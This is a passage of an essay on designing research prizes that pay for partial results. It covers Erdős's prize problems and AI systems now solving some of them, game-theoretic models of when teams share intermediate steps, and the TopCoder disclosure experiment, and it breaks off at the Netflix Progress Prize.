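They had missed a serious error. That summer Lars Edvard Phragmén, a young mathematician who was preparing the memoir for Mittag-Leffler's journal, asked Poincaré to clarify some obscure passages. While reworking the memoir, Poincaré discovered that one of his main conclusions was false. He had thought that two curves had to join up neatly, one describing paths that approach a certain repeating orbit and the other paths that leave it. But the curves can cross, and if they cross once they cross infinitely often. The resulting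 motion is so tangled that a tiny change at the start can lead to a very different path.

Mittag-Leffler had already sent out copies. He recalled them without saying why, and Poincaré paid about 3,600 crowns for the wasted printing, over a thousand more than he had won. The corrected version, published in 1890, contains the first mathematical description of what people now call chaos, so the mistake led to the most famous part of the work.

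The judges had about seven months and recognised the memoir's value, but they missed its error. It came to light when a careful reader asked for details before publication. A sponsor of step prizes may have to decide faster. It could announce an award quickly but keep back some of the money until the proof is in print. Mittag-Leffler's behaviour suggests another risk of deciding early. Once he had honoured the memoir in the king's name, he had a reason to hide the error from the people who most needed to know about it.

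If the judges had insisted on an answer to the question as written, they would have turned down Poincaré and waited more than twenty years for a much less useful result. In 1912, Karl Sundman published his full account of a series that answers the question for three bodies, but the series converges too slowly for astronomers to use.

### How Erdős set his prices

Erdős had no jury and little money. He based each prize on his own estimate of a problem's difficulty after trying to solve it. His friend Ronald Graham recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math* (2017) that Erdős would describe a problem, say he had thought about it for a while without seeing how to solve it, and guess that it might be worth $25 or $100. Some prizes were in the thousands of dollars.

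Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has collected Erdős's problems on a website since 2023. He considers the prize amounts a reasonable guide to how hard or interesting Erdős thought a problem was, but warns that Erdős sometimes offered different sums for the same problem. The site shows the highest offer on record.

Erdős sometimes raised a prize when nobody made progress. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1982 he offered $300 for a proof or disproof of his conjectured upper limit, and he raised this to $500 around 1995, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*.

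In that case Erdős offered the same amount for either answer, but he did not always do so. One exception involves the Ramsey number *R*(*k*), the smallest number of guests at a party that guarantees either *k* people who all know each other or *k* people who are all strangers. The question is whether the *k*th root of *R*(*k*) approaches a single value as *k* grows. The Erdős Problems site records an offer of $100 for a proof that it does and $1,000 for a proof that it does not. Erdős called the second offer a joke, because he was certain that the limit exists. He also offered $250 for finding the limit's value, so the $100 prize rewarded a step towards that result. He had shown that any limit must lie between √2 and 4, and by 2025 other mathematicians had lowered the upper bound to about 3.8.

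A sponsor can reasonably offer different prizes for different answers to the same problem. The prizes can't change which answer is true, but they can influence which one researchers try to prove. A larger prize for the unlikely answer gives someone a reason to check what everybody else takes for granted, and it costs the sponsor little if everybody else is right.

Erdős occasionally paid for partial results too. The Erdős–Faber–Lovász conjecture is that if *n* groups each have *n* people, and any two groups share at most one member, then *n* colours are enough to give everyone a colour different from those of their fellow group members. In 1992 Jeff Kahn proved that slightly more than *n* colours are enough, with an excess that becomes negligible compared with *n* as *n* grows. Erdős gave him a "consolation prize" of $100, according to the Erdős Problems site, when a full proof was worth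 $500. In 2021 five mathematicians proved the conjecture for all sufficiently large *n*.

### The $10,000 prize for prime gaps

The largest prize Erdős offered was for a partial result about the gaps between consecutive prime numbers. Near a large number X the average gap is about log X, but some gaps are much longer. Many mathematicians believe the longest are about (log X)², but nobody is close to proving it. In 1938 Robert Rankin proved a far weaker bound, a formula multiplied by the constant 1/3. Erdős offered $10,000 for a proof that the 1/3 could be replaced by any number, however large, once X is big enough. A disproof would have earned the same, according to experimentalmath.info's *New results on the prime gap conjecture*.

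In August 2014 two proofs appeared, one by Kevin Ford, Ben Green, Sergei Konyagin and Terence Tao, and the other by James Maynard, who used different tools. Erdős had died in 1996 and Graham was looking after his prizes. In Quanta Magazine's *Prime Gap Grows After Decades-Long Lull*, published that year, Graham offered to honour this one. He later paid all five mathematicians, contributing $5,000 and taking part of the money from Erdős's remaining funds. Nobody had to decide which team was first. Erdős had called his original offer somewhat rash, and Graham agreed.

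The five then proved a stronger bound together. Tao offered $10,000 of his own money for a proof that the constant in the new formula could also be arbitrarily large. OpenAI's *Improved Long Gaps Between Primes* reports that two of the company's models improved the bound further in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol found the first improvement, and GPT-6 Astra found the second, with a complete proof in Lean. In the table, log₂X means log log X, log₃X means log log log X, and so on.

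| Year | Proved by | The longest gap below X is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Rankin | 1/3 × log X × log₂X × log₄X / (log₃X)² |
| 2014 | Maynard; Ford, Green, Konyagin and Tao | Rankin's formula with any constant instead of 1/3 |
| 2014 | All five together | A constant × log X × log₂X × log₄X / log₃X |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | A constant × log X × log₂X / log₄X |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | A constant × log X × (log₂X)² × log₄X / (log₃X)² |

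GPT-5.6 Sol's bound seems to satisfy Tao's condition, because it exceeds the 2014 joint bound by a factor that grows without limit. It is unclear whether anyone has asked Tao for the prize money.

Anyone who knows the notation can put these five results in order, but it is harder to decide how much prize money each deserves. The last bound beats Rankin's by a factor of log₂X, which is only about 5 when X is 10¹⁰⁰, yet it took 88 years to prove. Fixed thresholds worked for the longitude prize partly because sailors could say what 30 miles was worth to them compared with 60. Nobody needs a prime gap of a particular length, so Erdős had to rely on his sense of how hard the next improvement would be.

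### Two near-solutions

Erdős had offered $500 for the distinct distances problem. Guth and Katz obtained the conjectured exponent and fell short only in the logarithmic factor. Graham discussed their result with the audience at a Canadian Mathematical Society meeting and agreed that it deserved $250, according to Indiana University's *Mathematician credited with solving one of combinatorial geometry's most challenging problems* (2011). It is unclear from the announcement whether he had paid it. More than a decade later the exact conjecture was still open, with a $500 prize, so the decision apparently did not reduce the amount offered for proving it.

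Graham decided differently about the "happy ending" problem, which also carried $500. Erdős and George Szekeres conjectured that any 2ⁿ⁻² + 1 points, with no three on a line, include *n* that form a convex polygon. In 2016 Andrew Suk came close by proving that 2ⁿ⁺ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ points are enough, where *o*(*n*) is a term that becomes negligible compared with *n* as *n* grows. Graham told Quanta Magazine in 2017 that he admired the work and would like to reward it somehow, but that "it's hard to know where to draw the line" if he did.

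He had drawn one for Guth and Katz. Both results got the main term right and missed by a smaller factor, and it is hard to find a principle that gives one $250 and the other nothing. Perhaps the audience made the difference. This hardly matters with $250 at stake, and Guth and Katz later received other recognition for the result, including the Clay Mathematics Institute's *2015 Clay Research Award*. With $250,000 at stake, a researcher deciding whether to publish a near-solution would have wanted to know the rule.

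### Who pays now

Graham died in 2020. The Combinatorics Foundation, a nonprofit in Iowa, now honours the prizes, and the mathematician Steve Butler handles claims. The foundation's *Erdős Problems* sets two conditions. The offer must appear in one of Erdős's own publications, which excludes sums that people remember only from his lectures. The solution must appear in a reputable peer-reviewed journal, and no earlier solution may have appeared in a similar venue. The foundation accepts no legal obligation and may pay all, part or none of a prize. It may also split the money among several people who were key to a solution.

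The terms do not mention AI, although AI systems have solved many of the problems since late 2025. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems counts 1,221 problems in Bloom's database on 17 October 2026, 576 of them resolved. People or AI systems have also solved 17 of the 68 harder problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all of which were open in August 2026.

At least two of the problems AI has solved carry a cash prize. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which is worth $500. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the paper's only named author was "OpenAI", that nine mathematicians wrote a companion paper simplifying the proof, and that others improved the result substantially within weeks. If OpenAI claimed the prize from the foundation, Butler would have to decide whether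 the company was the solver and whether the nine mathematicians were among the key people.

The other is Problem 119, about polynomials whose zeros all lie on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. In 1957 Erdős asked three increasingly hard questions about how large such polynomials must become on that circle. Gerold Wagner answered the first in 1980, and József Beck answered the second in 1991, in a 44-page paper. Erdős offered $100 for the third. In July 2026 GPT-5.6, prompted by a mathematician named Korsky, answered it in one page. *AI领走埃尔德什100美元赏金！44页顶刊没解的题，它一页纸答出* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, announced in its headline that AI had collected the bounty, but its evidence is that Bloom's site had changed the problem's status to solved. That change does not trigger a payment, and Bloom says "No" to people who ask whether he will pay them for a solution.

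No public report exists of the foundation paying or refusing a claim for an AI solution. Its rules would already stop some bad claims. At Christmas 2025 two AI enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, thought they had used a model to solve Problem 333, until another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Two months earlier an OpenAI executive had credited GPT-5 with solving ten open problems, and Bloom replied that the model had only found papers he did not know about. His site lists a problem as "open" if he is unaware of a solution, so a sponsor that paid whenever the status changed would also be paying for literature searches. Those may well deserve some payment, but less than a proof.

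People used to ask Erdős what he would do if all his problems were solved at once. He answered that even the strongest bank could not repay all its customers on the same day, and that a run on the bank was more likely than all his problems being solved at once. A sponsor who offers hundreds of prizes today should take the possibility of simultaneous solutions more seriously than he did, and limit how much it pays out each year.

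### Did the money matter?

The evidence on motives is mostly anecdotal. Erdős paid his first large sum, $1,000, to Endre Szemerédi in 1974 for proving that any set containing a fixed fraction of the whole numbers includes evenly spaced sequences of every length. Graham said that Szemerédi took up the problem because he "could certainly use the money". Tao said he worked on prime gaps because he felt taunted by basic questions he couldn't answer, though he was also pleased to have finally solved an Erdős prize problem. After Erdős's death, Graham let winners choose between a cheque they could cash and one signed by Erdős that they could only frame. His offer suggests that at least some winners wanted more than the money.

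Comparing problems that had prizes with problems that didn't would not show whether the money helped, because Erdős put higher prices on harder problems, which might stay open longer anyway. By offering a prize, Erdős also told other mathematicians that he had tried the problem and thought it worth their time. This may have attracted more people than the $25 did, and it would not work for a sponsor whose opinion mathematicians respected less.

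The prize money is trivial for AI companies. In May 2026 a team at Google DeepMind reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means per problem attempted, each success cost around $10,000, as much as Erdős's largest prize. The companies want recognition, and they can get it by solving problems on Bloom's list because mathematicians already regard these as real problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying now that AI can solve them, and told Quanta Magazine that "there is no point anymore". His chance of being first has fallen, but the prizes are as large as before and he does not seem to be talking about money.

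### Choosing among the three

Before announcing a step prize, the sponsor can write down the exact condition for payment and ask a clever colleague to find the easiest way to meet it. For the parcel problem from the first section, "We will pay $5,000 for a proof that 5n moves are always enough" passes this test. Even an ugly proof would establish the bound, and the sponsor can promise more for 4n and 3n. A threshold is suitable when the sponsor would be glad to pay for anything that reaches it and can say roughly what the next improvement is worth.

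The offer "We will pay $2,000 to whoever settles the case of two weights" also works, but no scale connects this case with the 5n bound, so it is better to price each question separately. Whoever sets the prices must know the subject well enough to write many good questions, and accept that some of the prices will turn out to be silly. The sponsor should say whether a disproof earns the same as a proof, and what happens to the rest of the money if someone nearly succeeds.

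"We will pay for a useful new measure of disorder" fails because the colleague can quickly invent a dozen measures and argue that each is useful. Only a judge can assess this kind of step, preferably after other people have had time to read the work and try it. The sponsor should then announce the judges' names and a minimum total that they must give away, so that researchers don't have to rely on goodwill alone. It can run such a fund alongside either of the other methods, as Parliament did in 1714. If it can't find judges whom the researchers trust, it would do better to leave that kind of work to grants.

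## Dividing the money between early steps and the final result

A sponsor who has listed the steps towards a solution still has to decide how much of the prize money to spend on each. A larger payment for an early step gives teams more reason to publish it, but leaves less for the final result. Banerjee and colleagues calculated how large the early payments must be for sharing to be in every team's interest. Paying for each step in proportion to its difficulty is enough, and in simple projects the early payments can be smaller.

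### A race in steps

In the model, a project consists of steps, and a team can start a step only when it knows the solutions to all the steps that lead to it. The project ends when every step has been solved. The first team to publish the solution to a step collects a fixed payment for it, even if another team found the solution earlier without publishing it. After solving a step, a team can publish at once or withhold the solution for as long as it likes while it works on the next step.

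The time a team needs to solve a step follows an exponential distribution, so its chance of solving the step in the coming week is the same however long it has been trying. A team's speed is one divided by the average time it needs. When several teams work at once, each team's chance of finishing first is its share of their combined speed. For example, a team that needs six months on average is twice as fast as one that needs a year, so if only those two compete, it has a two-thirds chance of finishing first.

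### Two teams and two steps

Suppose two equally able teams are working on a problem that takes two steps. Each team, working alone, would need six months on average for the first step and a year for the second. The sponsor pays *R*₁ for the first step and *R*₂ for the second.

If both teams publish the first step as soon as they solve it, each has an even chance of winning each payment. Each team therefore expects to win (*R*₁ + *R*₂)/2.

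Now suppose Team A keeps the first step private until it has solved both, while Team B still publishes at once.

| What happens | Probability | Team A then expects |
|---|---|---|
| A solves the first step before B, then solves the second before B solves the first | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | *R*₁ + *R*₂ |
| A solves the first step before B, but B solves and publishes it while A is still working on the second | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | *R*₂/2 |
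| B solves the first step before A and publishes it | 1/2 | *R*₂/2 |

In the first two rows, A is working on the year-long step while B is working on the six-month one, so B is twice as likely to finish first. Once B has published, each team has an even chance of winning the second payment, because under the exponential distribution the time A has already spent on the second step makes no difference.

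Multiplying each payment by its probability and adding the rows gives

(*R*₁ + *R*₂)/6 + *R*₂/6 + *R*₂/4 = (2*R*₁ + 7*R*₂)/12.

Withholding is better for A when this is more than (*R*₁ + *R*₂)/2, which happens when *R*₂ is more than four times *R*₁.

If the sponsor has $1,000,000 and pays $100,000 of it for the first step, A expects about $542,000 from withholding and $500,000 from sharing. If the first step pays $300,000, A expects only about $458,000 from withholding, so A should share. The two strategies are equally good when the first step pays $200,000.

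A's options just after it solves the first step show why. If A withholds the solution, it has a two-thirds chance of losing the first payment to B, but its chance of winning the second payment rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With a first payment of $100,000, A gives up about $67,000 on average to gain one-sixth of the $900,000 second payment, or $150,000. With a first payment of $300,000, it gives up $200,000 to gain about $117,000.

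B can make the same calculation. The payments always add up to $1,000,000, so whatever A gains by withholding comes from B. When the first step pays $100,000, B can get back to an average of $500,000 only by withholding too. Both teams then expect the same money as if they had both shared, so in money, at least, this isn't quite the prisoner's dilemma that Strevens describes. But the solution takes 11 months on average instead of nine, so the teams lose two months of their time and the sponsor waits longer for its answer.

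### The rule for longer projects

The same reasoning works for more teams and more steps. Suppose a team has solved step 1, has not published it, and is working on a later step 2. Let *a*₂ be the team's own speed on step 2, and let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be its rivals' combined speeds on the two steps. The team should publish step 1 if

*b*₁ × *R*₁ ≥ *a*₂ × *R*₂ × *b*₂/(*a*₂ + *b*₂).

The left side is the average loss per month from withholding, since the rivals may solve step 1 and take the payment. The right side is the average gain per month, since the team may solve step 2 while it is the only one working on that step. It would then secure a payment that its rivals would have had a *b*₂/(*a*₂ + *b*₂) chance of winning if it had shared step 1. Banerjee and colleagues prove that if the steps form a single line, and this condition holds for every team and every pair of earlier and later steps, then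 no team can do better by withholding while all the others share.

The condition is simpler if a team that is twice as able is twice as fast at every step. The sponsor can then divide each payment by the months of work the step should take. The earlier step's monthly rate must be at least α times the later step's, where α is the strongest team's share of the teams' total ability. With two equal teams, α is one-half. If the earlier step should take six months and pays $200,000, its rate is about $33,000 a month. This just meets the condition if the later step should take a year and pays $800,000, because that rate is twice as high.

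For the same two steps and the same $1,000,000, the first payment has to be larger if one team is much stronger than the others.

| Strongest team's share of total ability | Smallest first payment that makes sharing worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10 percent (ten equal teams) | about $48,000 |
| 50 percent (two equal teams) | $200,000 |
| 90 percent | about $310,000 |

When a team has many rivals, it will probably lose the payment for any step it withholds, so even a small payment is enough to make it publish. A dominant team is unlikely to lose the payment by waiting.

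A sponsor who does not know which teams will enter can pay in proportion to difficulty, here about $333,000 for the first step and $667,000 for the second. Both steps then pay the same amount per month of expected work. Since α is always less than one, this split is enough for any mix of teams.

The proportional payment also protects against secret alliances. If nine of ten equal teams shared results among themselves and hid them from the tenth, they would act like a single team with 90 percent of the ability. The smallest safe first payment would then rise from about $48,000 to about $310,000, which is still less than the proportional payment.

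Projects in which several steps are open at once need a stricter rule. The payment per month for a step must be at least as high as for every later step that depends on it, with no discount. Suppose Team A has solved a lemma and is using it to work on a theorem, while Team B is busy with an unrelated lemma that pays better. A is in no immediate danger of losing its payment to B, and publishing the lemma might only draw B to the theorem. Proportional payments still make sharing worthwhile in this case.

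Banerjee and colleagues showed that sharing is one stable outcome for three or more teams, but not that it is the only one. Teams might also all withhold their results because the others did. Banerjee and colleagues could rule this out only if enough teams promised in advance to share. Heesen (2017), in *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game*, proved that no such promise is necessary under the proportional rule, or when earlier steps pay relatively more. This holds whether or not teams know that their rivals have unpublished results. He also showed that people who are not perfectly rational, but switch to strategies that work better, are likely to end up sharing.

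### How much time sharing saves

Sharing saves more time when there are more steps and more researchers. Suppose a project has *m* equally hard steps that must be solved in order, and each of *n* equally able researchers, working alone, would need a month on average for each step. If everyone shares, all *n* researchers are always working on the same unsolved step, so on average they solve each step in 1/*n* months and finish the project in *m*/*n* months.

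If only the last step pays, publishing an earlier one earns nothing and helps rivals, so nobody does it. Each researcher has to work through all *m* steps alone, repeating the others' work. The luckiest will finish sooner than average, but the project still takes time of order *m*, as long as *m* is at least of order log *n*. With ten researchers and 20 steps, the project takes two months on average if they share their results and about 14 months if they don't.

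Banerjee and colleagues prove that when abilities differ only in overall speed, sharing gives the shortest possible average time, even for projects with many branches. This is no longer true if researchers specialise. Suppose there are ten specialists and ten independent tasks, and each specialist needs a month on average for the task in their own field and nine months for any other. If they each do their own task, all ten tasks are done after about 2.9 months on average. But some payment schemes that encourage sharing also make one task at a time so much more attractive than the rest that all ten specialists work on it together, and the ten tasks then take five months on average. Exactly proportional payments avoid this when abilities differ only in overall speed, because researchers have no reason to prefer one open step to another. A sponsor who knows that the field is full of specialists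 should avoid paying far more for one open task than for the others.

### When a prize makes a field more secretive

Boyer studied a similar race between two equally able scientists who want credit for their publications. In his model, each scientist has a fixed chance *p* of solving the current step in each period. If all the steps are equally hard and earn equal credit, publishing each one immediately is better than saving everything until the end, regardless of how many steps there are or how hard they are.

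When two steps are equally hard, a scientist does better to withhold the first if the second earns more than (2 − *p*)/(1 − *p*) times as much. For hard problems, where *p* is small, this is about twice as much. The condition from Banerjee and colleagues gives the same answer for two equal teams. Likewise, if both steps earn equal credit but the second is more than about twice as easy, the scientist does better to solve it before publishing anything.

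Boyer suspects that in a long chain of uneven steps, scientists would hold back the poorly rewarded ones and publish them with the next valuable result. A sponsor who pays very little for a minor lemma may therefore see it only as part of a later paper, just as if the prize had not listed it.

Heesen's view that ordinary scientific credit is often enough to make sharing worthwhile assumes that early results earn credit roughly in proportion to their difficulty. How unequal the competitors are also matters. Suppose two steps earn the same credit, but everyone can solve the second 50 percent faster than the first. A scientist more than twice as productive as their only rival should then withhold the first step, while the rival should still publish it.

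A winner-takes-all prize can upset this balance. Suppose two equal teams are working on a problem with two steps. The first takes six months, and publishing it is worth $50,000 in academic credit. The second takes a year, and publishing it is worth $100,000. The teams will share the first step because the second is worth only twice as much. If a sponsor then offers $1,000,000 for the complete solution, the second step becomes worth $1,100,000, or 22 times as much as the first, and both teams will keep the first step private. They would share again only if the sponsor moved at least $180,000 of the prize to the first step. This is one way prizes could bring back secrecy, a worry that Williams reports.

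### What it costs to come second

In these models, the first team to publish a step gets the whole reward. Hill and Stein found in their protein data that a team that comes second can still get a good deal of academic credit, so withholding is less dangerous than it is in the models.

The later the losing team's paper was, the more citations it lost. When the two structures became public within about a month of each other, they received the same number of citations. When the loser was about eight months behind, it received roughly half as many as the winner. Hill and Stein point out that this may partly be because weaker projects take longer. But a team that has withheld a finished proof can post it soon after its rival does and may then lose little academic credit, so cash reserved for the first team to publish penalizes delay more reliably. If the team loses no credit, the sponsor in the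 last example has to move $200,000 to the first step instead of $180,000.

Coming second can also hurt a career. Work that scientists published in the five years after losing a race received 20 percent fewer citations than the winners' work. The difference was 34 percent for scientists with at most seven years of publishing experience and 16 percent for the others. A junior researcher may prefer a guaranteed $100,000 to a gamble with a slightly higher average payoff. That researcher would publish earlier than the models predict, because people in the models care only about the average payoff.

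Being first did not guarantee most of the credit, either. A team with a strong reputation received 65 percent of the combined citations when it beat a lesser-known team, but a lesser-known team received only 46 percent when it beat one with a strong reputation. A prize could help because the sponsor can pay the lesser-known team the full amount for coming first, even if other researchers prefer to cite its famous rival.

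The protein data also support the assumption that publication helps rivals. Hill and Stein looked separately at teams that had collected their experimental data but not finished their structure when a rival's structure became public. These teams were more likely to use a technique that starts from a similar known structure. They also took 1.4 years longer to publish than teams beaten at the last moment, and added more structures and more analysis of what the protein does. So a losing team can still build on the winner's result.

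Larger rewards for being first may also lower the quality of the work. Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the most promising projects attract the most competitors, and that scientists rush these projects most because they fear being beaten. A sponsor who offers a large step payment should therefore expect some hurried proofs and allow time to check them.

### Teams that can leave the race

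Banerjee and colleagues assume that every team stays until the end. Bergstrom and colleagues let researchers decide whether to enter each stage, based on the cost of preparing and the value of the other work they would give up. In a one-stage race, they expect the best-resourced researchers to enter and the rest to stay out, because each new entrant reduces everyone's chance of winning. A prize may therefore attract a few strong teams instead of many equal ones. If so, α will be high and early steps must pay close to their full proportional share.

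In one example, publishing partial results delays the solution. Two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, study how a bacterium moved from songbirds to domestic ducks and geese. The work has two equally hard stages, and Daniela is 5/3 times as fast as Elton. The first stage earns 60 units of credit and the second earns 30. Preparing for the second stage costs each of them 6 units.

After subtracting the value of the other work they would give up, the second stage is worth 15 units to the two of them together. Elton has a 6/16 chance of winning it, so he expects to gain about 5.6 units. That is less than the 6 he would have to spend, so he leaves after the first stage. With these numbers, a full solution takes 2.44 units of time on average. If they could publish only the complete solution, both would stay until the end, and one of them would finish after 2.31 units on average, even though they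 would duplicate each other's work.

Bergstrom and colleagues also calculate that publication would make society worse off, reducing the net benefit from 55.28 to 51.03. However, their stated costs and benefits seem to make publication the better option, at roughly 54 compared with 45, because solving the problem slightly sooner without publication is not worth Elton's extra time and preparation. The example is better evidence that publishing partial results can delay a solution than that it can make society worse off.

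The delay comes from how the rewards are divided. The two stages are equally hard, but the first earns twice as much. If each earned 45 units, Elton would expect to earn 11.25 units from the second stage, more than the 6 he would pay to prepare for it, so he would stay. Both scientists would still publish the first stage immediately, and the average time would fall to 1.88 units, shorter than under either of the other arrangements. Here, paying in proportion to difficulty encourages people both to share and to keep competing.

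If preparing for the last stage were expensive enough, Elton would leave even under an equal split. The sponsor could then pay some of the preparation costs directly, or make the final payment larger and accept some secrecy. Bergstrom and colleagues note that a field experiment found more participation when contestants did not have to disclose partial results. Putting most of the money into the early steps would never discourage sharing when the steps form a line, but it could leave few people willing to attempt the hardest part, so a sponsor should not do it just to be safe.

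### What the sponsor has to know

The proportional rule requires a list of solvable steps, each necessary for the final result, and researchers must know which steps depend on which. (In other models, contestants learn from one another's results whether a problem is solvable.) Few open problems in mathematics come with such a list. In the distinct distances problem, Elekes and Sharir's restatement was a crucial step, but a sponsor could hardly have set a prize for it before anyone had thought of it. A counterexample to a popular approach can save a lot of time, but it doesn't fit the model either, because the final proof doesn't need it. A judge can still apply the rule afterwards by paying for unexpected steps according to how hard they seem to have been, but this encourages sharing only if researchers expect to be paid this way.

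The sponsor must also estimate how hard the steps are. Only their relative difficulty matters, so it does no harm to think that every step will take twice as long as it really does. A sponsor does run into trouble if it underestimates an early step and overestimates a later one. If every estimate is within a fraction ε of the true value, proportional payments still make sharing worthwhile in a line of steps as long as

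ε ≤ (1 − α)/(1 + α).

With two equal teams, this allows errors of up to a third. For example, if the sponsor thinks the six-month step will take four months and the year-long step will take 16, it will pay $200,000 and $800,000, which is just enough. With ten equal teams, errors of up to 82 percent are safe. If one team has 90 percent of the ability, the limit is only about 5 percent, and no sponsor can estimate the difficulty of an unsolved problem that well. A new tool that speeds up some steps much more than others could also suddenly make a good set of payments wrong.

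Teams need less information than the sponsor, because a team deciding whether to share its progress only has to know what fraction of the total ability it has. It may still misjudge that fraction, since researchers often don't know who else is working on a problem. A team that overestimates its lead may withhold when it shouldn't, unless the payments are close to proportional.

The exponential distribution is harder to justify. Heesen cites studies showing that scientists' output of papers and patents over time fits it quite well, including in mathematical logic. But these studies measure how often people publish, which is weak evidence of how long one hard proof takes. Someone who has worked on a proof for a year is often closer to finishing it than someone who started yesterday. Banerjee and colleagues argue that this makes withholding less attractive than in their model, since rivals may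 be about to solve the same step. But it also lets a team that withholds a step build up a lead on the next one and keep part of that lead after its rivals catch up. It is unclear which effect is larger.

A team may also lose less by publishing than the models imply. In Boyer's model, a rival who reads the paper catches up completely, but he points out that authors usually know things they didn't write down. A sponsor could protect this advantage. *How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration Among Competing Parties* (Azar, Goldwasser and Park, 2016) describes a scheme in which competitors pool their data and then receive results in turn, each better than the last, so that each competitor has a chance to publish before the next receives theirs.

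Finally, in the models a team is paid as soon as it publishes. In practice, judges must first check the proof and agree that it counts as the promised step. Suppose the sponsor offers $300,000 for the first of our two steps and $700,000 for the second, but the teams think there is only an even chance that the judges will accept a correct solution to the first. The first payment is then worth $150,000 to them on average, and four times that is less than $700,000, so they will withhold their solution. They would be more willing to share if the sponsor offered only $210,000 for the first step but defined it clearly enough that they could be sure of being paid.

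## Requiring contestants to publish their methods during the contest

The models in the last section let each team decide when to publish. A sponsor can remove that choice by showing every submission to the other contestants as soon as it arrives, or keep it but pay for a step only after the team publishes its method. The best evidence on automatic disclosure comes from an experiment with 733 programmers. The Netflix Prize and the Vesuvius Challenge, a contest to read burnt Roman scrolls, made publication a condition of payment, and each offered about $1 million.

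### The TopCoder experiment

*“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) describes a two-week contest on TopCoder, a platform for programming competitions. Harvard Medical School supplied the task, which was to write a program that identifies the gene segments that make up each of 100,000 genetic sequences. The platform tested each submission automatically and returned a score for accuracy and speed.

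The researchers ranked the 733 people who signed up by their past performance on the platform. They then went down the ranking three people at a time and randomly assigned one to each of three groups, so that the groups had similar skills. Each group had 244 or 245 members, its own rules and $2,000 in prizes.

Under final disclosure, contestants could see one another's scores but not their code, and could not communicate. At the end of each week, the five highest scorers shared $1,000, with $500 for the winner.

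Under intermediate disclosure, everyone in the group could see each submission's full code, score and author as soon as it was submitted. The five highest scorers shared only $500 a week, with $250 going to the winner. The other $500 went to people whose earlier code the top five had used. To identify them, contestants listed the submissions they had drawn on and estimated how much of their own program came from each.

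The mixed group worked in secret for the first week. All its code then became visible, and it followed the intermediate rules for the second week.

| | Final disclosure | Mixed | Intermediate disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score that put a contestant in the top tenth | 47 | 61 | 94 |
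| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Intermediate disclosure discouraged people from competing. Over a quarter fewer people entered than under final disclosure, and entrants submitted about three programs each instead of seven. They also reported working an average of 10 hours instead of 14, although only 60 percent of contestants answered that question.

The best programs were nevertheless much better under intermediate disclosure. Of the 33 people who competed under it, 30 read other people's code, and they looked at an average of 34 submissions each. Most of them stayed close to the best score so far and improved together. Under final disclosure, individual scores rose and fell with no common pattern. Open code mainly helped the strongest contestants, since the median score was slightly lower than under final disclosure.

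Some of the lost effort may have been due to smaller prizes rather than to openness. The prizes for the best programs were half as large under intermediate disclosure, because the rest of the money rewarded reuse. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

It is also hard to tell how much openness narrowed the search. Three experts identified ten basic techniques in the programs and counted each combination of techniques as an approach. Contestants under intermediate disclosure tried 30 percent fewer approaches, but they also made far fewer submissions. They tried one approach for every five submissions, compared with one for every twelve under final disclosure. The spread of submissions across approaches is better evidence of copying. By a standard measure, submissions were about 50 percent more concentrated under intermediate disclosure, so a larger share of them used the same few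 combinations.

Joho the Blog's *Karim Lakhani on disclosure policies and innovation*, rough notes on a 2014 talk, reports that one contestant got around the disclosure rule by holding his work back until the end, when nobody else could benefit from it. He won the top prize in the second week. Other contestants shamed him in the forums, and he admitted that he felt bad about it. An automatic disclosure rule can only reveal what people submit, so contestants can still read everyone else's work while hiding their own.

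The main weakness of the experiment is that Boudreau and Lakhani ran each set of rules only once. They wanted to see how a whole population decides whether to compete, which required large groups and left nobody for a second trial. Having only one trial matters most under intermediate disclosure, where contestants' results depend on one another. If one person has a brilliant idea on the second day, everyone else can copy it and the whole group's results improve. The mixed group offers some reassurance, because it fell between the others on entry, submissions, approaches and best score. But Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that openness generally gives better solutions for less effort. They are more confident that there is a trade-off, with openness making reuse easier but weakening the incentive to compete.

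### Why a proof is different

Boudreau and Lakhani deliberately chose a task where contestants could improve their solutions little by little, rather than one where an answer is either right or wrong. A contestant who copied a rival's trick could submit the new program and see whether its score went up. Copying was therefore a fairly safe way to make progress, and contestants could easily tell whose code was worth reading.

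In the parcel problem, a new measure of disorder has no score. Suppose one team uses such a measure to prove the 5n bound and has to publish it immediately. The other nine teams adopt it because it is the only method that has worked so far, and within a year they have lowered the bound to 3n. They may then find that no argument based on this measure can go below 3n. If they hadn't known about it, a few of them might have spent the year on an approach that could reach 2n. In his talk, Lakhani also worried that contestants who see each other's work may settle on a solution that they can't improve with small changes, even though a better one exists.

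Publishing half-finished theory also takes more work than publishing code, both for the author and for everyone else. Every program on TopCoder ran, however badly, but an unfinished proof may contain an error that takes a specialist a week to find. If ten teams have to post every draft, they may spend much of their time looking for one another's mistakes.

On the other hand, sharing can save far more time in theoretical work. A programmer who doesn't see a rival's trick might lose a day, while a team that has to rediscover the 5n bound loses three months. The experiment gives little evidence of how these effects would balance over several years. It also doesn't show how people would behave with $1 million at stake, since the most anyone could win for the best program under intermediate disclosure was $250 a week.

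### The Netflix Progress Prizes

Netflix (2006) offered $1 million for predicting customers' film ratings with an error 10 percent smaller than its own system's. Until a team won it, Netflix also offered a $50,000 Progress Prize each year to the team with the smallest error, if that error was at least 1 percent below the previous winner's or, in the first year, below that of Netflix's own system.

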